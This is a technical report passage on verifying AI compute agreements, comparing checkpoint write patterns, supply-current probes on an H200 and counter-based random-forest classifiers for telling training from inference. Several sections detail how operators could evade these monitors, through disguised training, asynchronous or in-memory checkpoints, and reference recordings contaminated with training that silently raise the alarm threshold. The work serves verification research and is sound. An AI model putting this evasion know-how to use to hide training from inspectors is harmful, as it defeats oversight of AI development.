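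Lablup found 523 checkpoint saves by flagging any moment when the servers together wrote more than 20 GB a second. This method worked with readings taken only every 30 seconds, whereas finding the training cycle in power draw requires much more frequent measurements.

For most of the period, the saves came every 2.2 hours, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes. The interval rose to 3.3 hours when the developers switched to longer texts, which slowed each iteration. It fell to 1.4 hours in the last stage, when they saved more often.

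Under the Young-Daly rule, the interval would have been 45 minutes for most of the run, a third of the actual figure. Lablup estimates that saving checkpoints and lost work took up 2.2% of training time, and the same formula gives 1.3% at the best interval. Because the difference is so small, developers have a lot of freedom in choosing an interval, and a verifier can't work it out in advance from the failure rate. It makes more sense to look for writes that repeat at a steady interval, whatever its length.

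Lockwood's 40 runs were larger, with more than 1,024 GPUs each and models of 45 billion to over a trillion weights. Checkpoints reached the shared storage at 50 to 200 GB a second, with no clear relation to model size. In almost every run, these writes took less than 10% of the time. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), an older account of DeepSeek's cluster, describes much more frequent saves.

| Source | Time between saves | Time to write one |
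|---|---|---|
| *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, DeepSeek's cluster | Typically 5 minutes | A few seconds |
| Lockwood, one run with about 800 billion weights | 40 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Lablup, 102 billion weights | 1.4 to 3.3 hours | 18 to 32 seconds |

A short recording is of little use when saves are as far apart as Lablup's. If a run saves every 2.2 hours, only about 4% of five-minute windows contain the start of a save. A full day contains about 11 saves, enough to show whether they are regular and equal in size.

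Neither Lablup nor Lockwood measured a false-alarm rate for checkpoint writes, because both looked only at training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector doesn't provide one either, since none of its nine counters measures storage.

### How newer methods change the pattern

Several methods that developers use to reduce the time spent saving and recovering also make checkpoints harder to recognise from outside.

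The most common method is asynchronous saving. The chips copy their state to the host computer's memory, then resume training while the host writes it to storage. When Andersen and colleagues saved an 18 GiB checkpoint on one H100, training stopped for 28.6 seconds with an ordinary save and 8.4 seconds with an asynchronous one. Asynchronous saving therefore shortens the pause in computation that would otherwise confirm that a burst of writes came from training. Meta names GPUs waiting for checkpoints as one cause of the sudden changes in its data centre's power draw. The pause may not disappear completely. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about training the Apertus model on a supercomputer, reports a small but measurable drop in training speed during asynchronous writes.

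Asynchronous saving doesn't reduce the amount of data written, and it may make saves more frequent. Saxena and colleagues point out that *w* in the formula includes only the time for which training stops, so a shorter pause shortens the best interval between saves. Each background write should finish before the next one starts, which limits how short the interval can be.

Many developers probably also save in two stages, writing checkpoints often to the solid-state drives (SSDs) inside each server and copying one to shared storage less often. Lockwood infers this from the timing of the writes. The local copy is lost only if the whole server fails, which accounted for about 5% of failures in Meta's run. A verifier who can see only the shared storage would miss the more frequent saves.

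In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps small checkpoints, containing only what has changed, in the memory of the same server and its neighbours, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. They tested it on models with up to 40 billion weights.

Some research systems can recover without reading anything from storage. *PHOENIX* (2026) copies the optimiser's state to spare memory in every iteration and replaces a failed server while the job keeps running. A copy has to be on another server to survive the loss of the first, so this method probably adds network traffic as it removes writes to storage. The method in *All is Not Lost* (2025) keeps no copies, but it can't recover if two consecutive pipeline stages fail together.

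Large runs also split each checkpoint among many servers. In Meta's run, each GPU saved between 1 MB and 4 GB, which would be hard to notice in a single server's log. A verifier needs the total across the cluster, or at least a way to see that many servers are writing at once. In 88% of the saves that Lablup checked for simultaneous writes, at least 50 of the 60 training servers were writing at the same time. Servers that handle different users' requests don't need to coordinate their writes like this.

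Incremental saving also makes checkpoint sizes vary. *LayerCheck* (2026), a method for the later stages of training, writes only the layers that have changed meaningfully since the last save. Its many small checkpoints were up to 22.6 times smaller in total than those of an earlier method, LowDiff.

Developers still have reason to save a full checkpoint to durable storage occasionally. A power failure can wipe the memory of every server at a site, and developers may want to return to an earlier version if training goes wrong. But if frequent saves stay in memory or on local drives, full checkpoints could be written to durable storage many hours apart. A verifier would then need days of logs to find a pattern.

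### Cached attention state

Cached attention state is the main reason storage writes from serving can be mistaken for training checkpoints. Long conversations and coding agents produce and reuse so much of it that it often doesn't fit in memory, so operators write it to SSDs. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) describes this as standard practice and notes that DeepSeek's documentation mentions a disk-based cache in its commercial service.

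Irawan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gandalf*, used two one-day recordings of requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much cached state serving those requests would generate. Their estimates range from 81 to 240 TB a day, depending on the recording and the model used to answer the requests. They calculate that writing it all to SSDs could wear out even a 30 TB drive in less than a year. The Solar Open run wrote about 14 TB of checkpoints a day for most of the period, so you can't tell whether a cluster is training from the total amount it writes.

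Timing is more useful. Spread evenly over a day, 240 TB is 2.8 GB a second, well below the threshold of 20 GB a second that Lablup used to find checkpoints. A service ten times as large would exceed that threshold for much of the day, so a fixed threshold wouldn't work everywhere. A verifier would have to look for bursts that rise above the cluster's usual level and recur at regular intervals. Cached state normally reaches storage when users send requests or when memory fills up, and neither should happen on every server at once every two hours.

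Reads might also help distinguish the two, because a service stores cached state to read it back, often within minutes, whereas a training run reads a checkpoint mainly after a failure. Whether an observer can see this difference depends on the software. *Characterizing Predictability—Throughput Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache* (2026) compared two versions of a program that manages cached state. With the older version, the SSD recorded almost no reads, because the operating system still had the data in memory. Once the experimenters emptied that memory, the same requests caused about 1 GB of reads. In the drive's records, the older version could therefore look like a training run, which writes data and rarely reads it back.

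The newer version avoids storing the same data twice, which cut writes from 1.62 GB to about 12 MB for one set of exactly repeated requests. Three other sets still produced 2 to 5 GB of writes each. Operators also want their SSDs to last longer, and the system Irawan and colleagues propose extends SSD life by a factor of 7.3 on average, mainly by keeping short-lived data off the drives. A classifier calibrated on this year's serving software could therefore make different errors on next year's software.

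### Simulations, logs and other writes

Scientific simulations are harder to distinguish from training because they also save checkpoints to guard against failures. A climate or physics simulation may run for weeks on thousands of processors, and without checkpoints a failure would destroy its progress. *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (2023) describes how programs on supercomputers often alternate between computing and writing, and how checkpoints make the writing periodic. Engineers were using the Young-Daly rule for such programs long before large language models existed.

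Regular writes across a whole cluster are thus evidence of a long computation that would lose a lot of work if it had to restart. This could be training or a simulation, and neither would fit a declaration that the cluster only serves a model. If the operator has declared a simulation, the checkpoints can help confirm it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors pick two consecutive checkpoints of a simulation at random and repeat the computation between them.

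Logs and generated text are too small to be easily mistaken for checkpoints. If 10,000 H100s each produced 6,700 tokens a second, as in the earlier decoding example, and the operator stored all the text at about 4 bytes per token, the cluster would write around 270 MB a second. That is less than a hundredth of the rate of the slowest checkpoint transfers in Lockwood's survey. The same holds for batch inference that produces text. Images and video take up far more space, and a batch job that saves its results at fixed intervals could produce regular bursts of writes.

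Preparing a training dataset can involve as much data as saving many checkpoints. At 4 bytes per token, 17 trillion tokens take up 68 TB, about the size of 12 checkpoints of the 405-billion-weight model. But this work runs mostly on CPUs, which write results as they go. Preparing a dataset on a cluster also doesn't show that the same cluster will do the training.

Reading that dataset during training produces very little disk traffic. Andersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy training a small Llama model while reading less than 50 KiB a second from disk, though image models read more. In *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026), checkpoints accounted for 50% to 95% of the file operations traced in several models' Python code, but the tracing missed one model's many image reads.

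Loading a model moves as much data as saving one, but in the opposite direction. When the Solar Open run started or restarted, its servers together read up to about 230 GB a second, and loading typically took half an hour. A serving fleet also reads a lot of data when it starts up, so a surge of reads alone doesn't indicate training. If the operator first copies a new model to the SSDs inside the servers, those drives record large writes of equal size. But the shared storage records only reads, and outside reinforcement learning the copying doesn't repeat every few hours.

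A restart can provide better evidence than a single read or write. A failed training run has to read back the state it saved, so the storage log should contain a large write followed by a read of about the same size. A serving fleet normally reads a much smaller file that another job wrote. A simulation that restarts would produce the same pattern as training.

Small training runs may not produce checkpoint writes that stand out. If a developer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights by training added matrices with 700 million weights, the checkpoint needs to hold only those matrices and their optimiser state, which take up about 10 GB. The cached attention state of some long conversations is larger than that, and a short job might save its checkpoint only once.

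## The supply current of a single chip

A training run on one chip may send nothing through the network and save only a small file, but it still draws current in a distinctive pattern. A probe on the chip's supply cable can measure the current thousands or millions of times a second, fast enough to distinguish the parts of an iteration, including the optimiser update. A meter on the building's supply can't do this. Unlike the chip's own counters, the probe doesn't depend on software that the operator controls. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested such a probe, each on a single Nvidia H200.

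### How the probe works

A current creates a magnetic field around its cable, and the field changes whenever the current does. Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a thin coil of wire that closes into a loop around the cable. Kaczmarek, Ozimek and Cal (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Additional Measurement Error Introduced by Inductive Current Transformers*, give the voltage that the changing field produces in the coil:

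voltage = −M × rate of change of the current

M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape and number of turns. A circuit then adds up the voltage over time to recover the current. Nobody has to cut the cable or install anything on the computer.

The formula also shows that the coil can't measure a steady current, because a steady current produces no voltage. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it can't distinguish a chip drawing a steady 300 watts from one drawing a steady 600. It records the ripple on top of the steady current. Kernels starting and stopping cause this ripple, as do arithmetic units switching between work and waiting. A verifier who wants to estimate the amount of computation from energy would need a second instrument.

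The reading also depends on where the cable sits inside the loop, because moving it off centre changes M. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by using only measures that don't depend on the overall strength of the signal.

The power sensor built into the chip is a poor substitute for a probe. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used built-in sensors to record power every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. They warn that the sensors on A100 and H100 chips measure only part of the time and can miss brief changes in power. *FinGraV* (2024), a method for measuring the power of individual kernels, puts the possible error at up to 80% when a kernel is short compared with the sensor's averaging time. Rahman's detector relies on the chip's counters, which an operator could falsify. For that reason Rahman plans a follow-up with external sensors,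 according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the research-funding site Manifund.

### Why the optimiser update stands out

In the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices and uses each number it reads from memory many times, but in the optimiser update it uses each number only once. With Adam, it reads a weight, the weight's gradient and its two running averages, does about a dozen operations, and writes back the new weight and averages. If every number takes two bytes, the chip moves 14 bytes per weight and does less than one operation per byte, which is about as few as when decoding for a single user.

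Pati, Aga and colleagues (2021) found the same imbalance when they profiled the training of BERT, an early language model, in *Demystifying BERT*. In each update, the LAMB optimiser moved about four times the model's size through memory but did only a few simple operations on each number.

Memory speed therefore determines how long the update takes. For a model with 14 billion weights, the chip has to move 196 GB. An H200 can move about 4.8 TB a second, so the update takes about 41 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

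A chip waiting for memory usually draws less power than one multiplying matrices. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured both cases on H100 and H200 chips with a 700-watt power limit. Both chips reached the limit when multiplying matrices. A program limited by memory drew only about 350 watts on the H100 but at least 550 on the H200, whose memory is twice as fast and uses more power.

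By these figures, the update should halve the power draw on an H100 but cut it by only about a fifth on an H200. These estimates are rough because Ujeniya and colleagues ran each program for at least ten minutes and used 64-bit numbers, which developers don't use to train language models. But they suggest that the same training job could produce noticeably different traces on two closely related chips.

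Through a Rogowski coil, the update appears as a brief stretch in which the ripple is weaker. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it was quieter than the forward and backward passes and that more of its signal lay at low frequencies. They built a separate test for this dip:

1. Measure the strength of the signal in every half-millisecond of the recording.
2. Average the strength over 20 milliseconds at a time.
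3. Compute the depth of the lowest point:

   depth = 1 − lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median strength

4. Flag the recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal's power in the dip lies below 10 kHz.

A signal of constant strength has a depth of 0, and one that briefly falls by half has a depth of 0.5. The frequency condition excludes moments when the chip is idle, because the remaining signal is then mostly high-frequency noise. A single update can trigger the test even if the rest of the recording looks like inference.

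### Does this look like training?

In a study published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion weights during inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update. They made ten recordings of each combination of model and task, for a total of 680. They made another 250 recordings of 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip. Each recording lasted five seconds and contained about ten million readings a second.

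Two random forests, each a large set of decision trees that vote, classify the recordings. The first decides whether a recording shows AI work, and the second decides whether that work is training or inference. The forests use 30 measures of each recording. Most describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, and the rest describe how its strength varies over time, such as how regularly it repeats.

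Gargiulo and Kulp tested the method on unfamiliar models by dividing the models into five groups and testing the forests on each group after training them on the other four. The forests labelled 97% of recordings correctly. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

Because some classes had more recordings than others, they also calculated a macro-averaged F1 score. For each of the three classes:

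F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recordings assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of recordings in a class that the method finds. For training, recall is the detection rate. The macro-average counts all three classes equally, so a method can't score well while doing badly on the smallest one. It was 0.955, where 1 is perfect.

A much cheaper instrument would probably do nearly as well. Almost all of the signal from AI work lay below about 20 kHz, and the parts of an iteration differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million.

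When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in ways the detector hadn't seen, the detector caught between 48% and 100% of the recordings, or at least 98% with the dip test added. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The 97% applies to a narrower comparison than training against serving. The inference recordings contain only forward passes over whole batches of text, which resemble prefill, and no decoding. Using the same batch size for each model's inference and training recordings makes the test harder in one way, because only the task differs. But a real server also decodes, and decoding is limited by memory, just as the optimiser update is.

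A server that alternates between prefill and decode can therefore also switch between high and low current draw. In recordings by Wang and colleagues, this pattern repeated at a steady rate when a fixed number of requests started and finished together. The length of the dip should help to distinguish inference from training, though this would be harder with short answers. A long answer takes seconds to decode, while the update in the example takes 41 milliseconds.

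The non-AI workloads were also simple. Each repeated one basic operation, whereas a scientific simulation may switch between heavy arithmetic and heavy memory traffic in every step. The study doesn't show how often the detector would mistake such a simulation for training.

### Does this look like the declared work?

A verifier could instead check whether the chip is doing what the operator said it would do. This requires a declaration, such as "this chip serves a certain model and is otherwise idle", and a recording of the declared work for comparison. The verifier could then question anything that doesn't match the recording, whether or not it resembles training.

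*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains why this might work better between rival states than a trained detector. A detector trained on one country's chips may not work well on another country's hardware, software or models, and a capable operator may find a way around it. With this method, inspectors get temporary access to the code, so they know what is running when they record it. After they leave, they need only the measurements. They could make the recording while the model answers harmless questions, because its activity should look much the same when the questions are sensitive.

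That last assumption needs testing, because the data a chip processes can affect its current. Ujeniya and colleagues found that a chip drew up to 100 watts more when it ran the same computation on random numbers than on other data. Real questions probably differ from each other much less than random and constant numbers do, so their effect may be smaller.

*ShadowScope* (2025), a computer-security paper, uses a similar idea to check GPU programs. It compares a running program with a trusted recording of the same program, one segment at a time, so that small timing differences don't accumulate. The program has to emit markers showing where each segment begins, so an operator would have to agree to the method.

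In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, dated 24 November, Kimpson (2026) tested the approach on AI work. The study uses 23.4 hours of recordings of the current from one H200, made over several days at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, which Kimpson recorded separately.

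The method works as follows.

1. Cut the recordings of declared work into five-second windows and compute 25 measures for each, similar to those of Gargiulo and Kulp.
2. Build 500 random trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a measure and a cut-off at random and uses them to split the windows into smaller groups.
3. Run each new window through the trees. A window unlike the declared work ends up on its own after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
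4. Set the threshold with a second set of recordings of declared work, so that 5% of their windows exceed it.
5. Raise an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. During continuous monitoring, a new window starts every second.

This model is an isolation forest, fitted without any examples of AI training. At a threshold of 0.629, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained a complete training iteration, including disguised training that Kimpson had not adapted to the detector. The study doesn't measure the burden the disguises place on the operator.

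Kimpson then ran the method continuously on recordings from a separate day, when 188 episodes of training interrupted declared inference. They lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the method detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of those hours are not very informative because the chip was idle for 8.35 of them. The false alarm occurred while it was idle. The chip was decoding for only 0.475 hours, and that day's recordings include no declared prefill.

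If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, seeing none in *t* hours gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ *t* per hour. For decoding, the limit is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take a much longer recording. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, so a verifier would probably have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

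The scores for declared and undeclared work were also close. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while the undeclared work, which was training and non-AI work, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only in the first window of each decoding run.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference consists of the recordings used to train the model and those used to set the threshold. A mistake in either set can spoil the method, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

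If the recordings used to train the model and those used to set the threshold both omit a kind of permitted work, the method treats that work as foreign and raises an alarm whenever the operator does it. When Kimpson used only decode recordings for both, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and add the missing recording.

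If the reference recordings include training, the model learns to treat training as normal, and the method can then miss it without any sign of failure. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the reference recordings, the method flagged none of the full fine-tuning from another day, although it still flagged LoRA.

The threshold is the score that only the top 5% of windows in the second part exceed, so training in that part raises it. If slightly more than 5% of the windows contain training, and training scores highest, the threshold falls among the training scores, and hidden training that scores slightly lower goes undetected. Declared work raises even fewer alarms than before, so the monitor appears to be working well.

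An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first part but kept it in the second, the idle time scored so high that it raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The method then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

| Error in the reference | Effect on declared work | Effect on hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work missing from both parts | Constant alarms during that work | Still flagged, but among constant alarms |
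| Permitted work missing from the first part only | No alarms | Missed |
| Training in either part | Fewer alarms than usual | Can be missed |

A verifier can check a monitor that raises no alarms by running known training on the chip. When the idle time was missing, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this check would have exposed the fault at once. But the check isn't enough when training has raised the threshold only slightly, because ordinary training can still score above the threshold while hidden training, which looks more like the declared work, scores below it. The check therefore has to include training about as hard to recognise as what an operator might hide.

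Inspectors also have to make sure the operator can't train a model during the recording. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may check each item against a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

A reference from one recording session isn't enough either. Kimpson made short references from about four minutes of decoding on a single day, and they wrongly flagged 29% of decoding windows from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only the first window of each of five decoding runs, or 5 of 850 windows, though some of those runs were part of the reference.

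### What each approach needs

| | Does this look like training? | Does this look like the declared work? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings needed | Training, inference and other work, preferably with disguises | All declared work, with some training to test the monitor |
| Where to make them | Possibly on the verifier's own chips | On the operator's chips, under supervision |
| Access to the operator's code | Not necessarily | Temporary, and again for each new kind of work |
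| Unfamiliar permitted work | May count as training | Raises an alarm until inspectors record it |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work differs from the declaration |

A detector would be much more convenient if it worked on chips it had not been trained on. Neither study tested this on a second type of chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's forests detected the training of unfamiliar models, but were tested only on the card that supplied their data. Ujeniya and colleagues found one H200 whose memory consistently drew about 10% more power than that of the others, so even chips of the same type can differ.

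Kimpson partly tested how well detectors transfer by rebuilding two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and applying them to the new recordings, from the same type of card. One detector had learned only from ordinary work, and the other had also learned from disguised training. Both flagged all the ordinary training and none of the decoding, which partly answers the concern about decode.

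The first detector flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training, while the second flagged all of them. The first also missed a run of hidden training that the second caught. A verifier could not have predicted either result from the detectors' performance on the original recordings.

The differences may not all come from the workloads. The rebuilt method was only 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. Kimpson filtered those recordings while reducing them to the lower sampling rate, but did not filter the new ones. Gargiulo and Kulp's models were also at least 20 times as large as Kimpson's.

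Matching avoids part of this problem because inspectors record the reference on the chip they will monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier record the declared work on its own hardware, a compromise that Kimpson calls a hybrid. That would require less access to the operator's chips, but recordings made on one chip would again have to be valid for another.

The advantage seems to come more from the recordings than from the type of model. Kimpson also trained an ordinary classifier on recordings of both declared work and training from the monitored chip, and it too caught all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decoding, while the matching method raised none, but that period is too short to establish a difference.

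During non-AI work that the operator hadn't declared, the matching method was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier never raised an alarm. The matching method's alarms would be correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but they would waste the inspectors' time under one that prohibits only large training runs.

Whether matching is practical therefore depends on how many kinds of work an operator declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that most inference chips will run a small number of popular models, each of which could have its own reference. Kimpson found that one model could cover decode, prefill and idling. But a commercial server mixes prefill and decode in proportions that change with demand, and operators often update their models and software. Each change could require another visit, and Kimpson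 did not test how the reference would grow.

### From one chip to a cluster

Both studies used a single chip that exchanged no data with others. In a large run, each chip also waits for gradients from the rest of the cluster, which adds another dip to its power draw, and iterations take longer. Every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained at least one complete optimiser update, and Kimpson excluded windows with only part of an iteration from the detection rate. If an iteration takes 18.8 seconds, as in the Meta run described earlier, only about a quarter of five-second windows contain an update. A verifier would need windows of at least 20 seconds to be sure of including one.

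The update may also be too short to notice. Pati and colleagues found that it takes up a smaller share of each iteration's time when the iteration processes more text, or when developers split the model over more devices. In the earlier example of a model with 405 billion weights, each chip holds about 3.2 billion of them. To update these in mixed precision, an H100 would move about 30 bytes per weight, or 95 GB in total, which would take 28 milliseconds.

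If the developer also divides the optimiser's work among 128 copies of the model, each chip updates only 25 million weights, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's dip test averages its readings over 20 milliseconds, so it would hardly register the update. The wait for the gradient exchange might produce a longer dip around the update, but the detector would then rely on a different sign, which neither study recorded.

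Attaching the probe could be harder in a large cluster too. The H200 in both studies was a plug-in card with its own supply cable, and the probe still missed the current the card draws through its slot. Large training clusters mostly use modules that sit directly on a circuit board and have no separate cable to clamp. An inspector might have to measure a whole eight-chip server, and nobody has tested either method on the combined current of several chips.

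## Classifiers that combine several counters

A verifier who can't attach a probe may still be able to read the chip's own counters. No single counter separates training from serving well, but a classifier can combine several. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in June 2026 on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. They recorded nine counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation (the share of time the chip spends reading or writing memory), memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer.

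Rahman and Tajdari also showed why one measure isn't enough. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory, and training tends to fall within a certain range. On an H100, they ran 286 configurations of non-training work, mostly image classification and prefill, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the training range. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the share among ordinary services may be lower.

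### From readings to a decision

Their classifier works as follows.

1. Cut each recording into windows. In the main test, a window lasts 30 seconds and a new one starts every 15 seconds.
2. Compute 166 features for each window. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of the readings, such as average power.
3. Put the features through a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which votes for "training" or "not training".
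4. Flag the window if the share of votes for training exceeds a threshold.

Of the 166 features, 117 are the same 13 statistics, such as the average and the maximum, calculated for each of the nine counters. The rest describe how the readings change over time or relate to one another.

| Type of feature | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Average power | How hard the chip is working |
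| Variability | Standard deviation ÷ average | How much a reading varies for its level |
| Periodicity | Autocorrelation of power | Whether readings repeat after a given time |
| Relation | Correlation between power and memory use | Whether the two rise and fall together |

For a delay of *k* seconds:

autocorrelation = average of [(reading − mean) × (reading *k* seconds later − mean)] ÷ variance

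Suppose one chip's power alternates every second between 600 and 400 watts, and another chip's power takes the same two values equally often but in random order. Both average 500 watts with a standard deviation of 100 watts, so these two statistics can't distinguish them. But the autocorrelation at a delay of two seconds is 1 for the first chip and about 0 for the second.

With one reading a second, the features can't properly capture a cycle shorter than two seconds. That excludes the fast iterations of many small training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari instead look for slower patterns in power draw, such as the repetition of epochs (full passes through the training data).

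A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a window, such as whether its average power is above 400 watts. The software builds each tree from a random sample of labelled windows. At every branch, it considers only about 13 randomly chosen features and picks the question that best separates training from other work. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its sample, but the trees differ, so many of their mistakes cancel out in the vote.

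A tree can also interpret the same reading differently depending on the others. Steady power might suggest training if the chip's memory is full, but video processing if it is nearly empty. Logistic regression can't make this distinction because it adds up a weighted score for each feature. It labelled 89.8% of windows correctly, compared with 98.2% for the forest. XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, reached 98.1%, so the choice between the two tree methods makes little difference.

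### Keeping each run on one side of the split

Researchers measure accuracy by fitting a classifier to part of their data and testing it on the rest. The score would be misleadingly high if they divided the data in the simplest way, by shuffling all the windows and setting aside a fifth of them for the test.

A run in Rahman and Tajdari's collection yields about 19 windows on average, all from the same program with the same settings. Each window shares half its readings with the one before and half with the one after. If a random shuffle put 20% of windows in the test set, 96% of test windows would share readings with a window in the fitting set, because both neighbours of a test window would also be in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

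The forest could then score well by recognising individual runs. Suppose one training run occupies exactly 61,340 MB of memory throughout. A tree could associate that amount with training and label the run's test windows correctly, but that association would not help it classify any other run. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assigned whole runs to five groups. They fitted the forest to four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group.

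The same problem can arise when one job uses several chips. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published over 17,000 recordings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university cluster. Many jobs had more than one recording because each GPU was recorded separately. They used 80% of the recordings for fitting and the rest for testing, but don't mention keeping each job's recordings in the same set. GPUs in the same job often do nearly the same thing at the same time, so many test recordings may have had near-copies in the fitting set. If so, their best accuracy of 93% is too high an estimate for new jobs.

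### Accuracy on the whole collection

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs, which took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

| Work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion weights, LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | |
| Inference | 352 | Speech recognition, image generation, language models with up to 671 billion weights |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific programs, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips |

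The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Window length made little difference. Accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

Rahman and Tajdari introduce the 98.2% as a result for undisguised work, but they calculated it from 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so it must include most of the disguised training. They also report 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised work when the fitting data cover all nine GPU models. The 98.2% most likely covers undisguised and disguised training together, as their abstract implies.

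The mean accuracy was 95.2% on disguised training of a kind that was not in the fitting data. Including the hardest cases, where accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%, lowered the mean to 92.2%. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure the cost to the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp misquote the mean as 98.2%, which is the accuracy on the whole collection.

Rahman and Tajdari also compared the chip's power counter with a plug-in meter on one desktop computer. During ordinary work, each additional watt on the counter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall socket, with a typical error of 38 watts. This supports the counter's accuracy on a machine that nobody has tampered with.

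### Unfamiliar programs

Rahman and Tajdari ran roughly 150 programs, about nine times each. Because they split the data by run, the fitting set usually contained other runs of the program being tested. The 98.2% therefore mostly measures how well the forest classifies new runs of programs it was fitted on, perhaps on a different chip. A cloud provider's customers would run many programs that nobody had recorded.

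Rahman and Tajdari also ran a stricter test, which better indicates how the classifier would handle programs it wasn't trained on. Using only undisguised work, they left out one program at a time, trained the forest on all the others and tested it on the missing one. Average accuracy was still high, at 97.6%, but the programs came from the same researchers and often used the same software, so a customer's program could differ from them more than they differ from one another.

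*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) tested a different kind of unfamiliar work. It fitted a model only to the power draw of one GPU training Llama language models, then measured how far other recordings lay from the Llama recordings. Training of Qwen, another family of language models, lay close to them, while inference lay further away.

Power recordings from training an image classifier were also far from the Llama recordings, and those from training the older BERT model were near the boundary. The power pattern carried over from one family of language models to another, but not to every kind of training. This limitation may be acceptable for rules on general-purpose models, because the largest training runs mostly produce language models or similarly built models.

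### Unfamiliar chips

A regulator can't record every program on every new chip, so it matters whether a classifier works on chips it wasn't fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari fitted the forest to eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been the test model. The forest made no errors on eight of the nine. The exception was the B200, for which they report an accuracy of 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in a table.

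The test was easier than it sounds, because the other chips had apparently run many of the same programs, so most of the new chip's work was already represented in the fitting data. For most of the data-centre chips, the fitting data also included closely related chips. The collection has two versions of the A100 and two of the H100, and the H200 has the same architecture as the H100. The B200, the only data-centre chip of its generation in the collection, was also the only chip on which the forest made mistakes.

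Fitting the forest to one GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both the fitting and test data came from data-centre chips, but often fell below 50% when Rahman and Tajdari fitted the forest to a consumer card and tested it on a data-centre chip. Differences in scale probably explain part of this. A laptop card with 6 GB of memory can't produce a reading of 60 GB, so a tree fitted to it has no useful cut-off for that range. With recordings from several chips, the software can find features that work at any scale.

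Rahman and Tajdari did not report a test in which both the program and the chip were new. They also used only Nvidia chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make accelerators with their own counters, so a verifier would need to check which of those counters correspond to Nvidia's and refit the classifier.

### Limits of the recordings

The largest jobs used eight GPUs in one server, so no chip had to exchange gradients across a network. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain recognisable because they involve so much communication. That is plausible, but iterations in large runs can be much longer. If each iteration takes 18.8 seconds, as in the Meta run described earlier, a 30-second window contains only one or two, which is too few to show a regular cycle.

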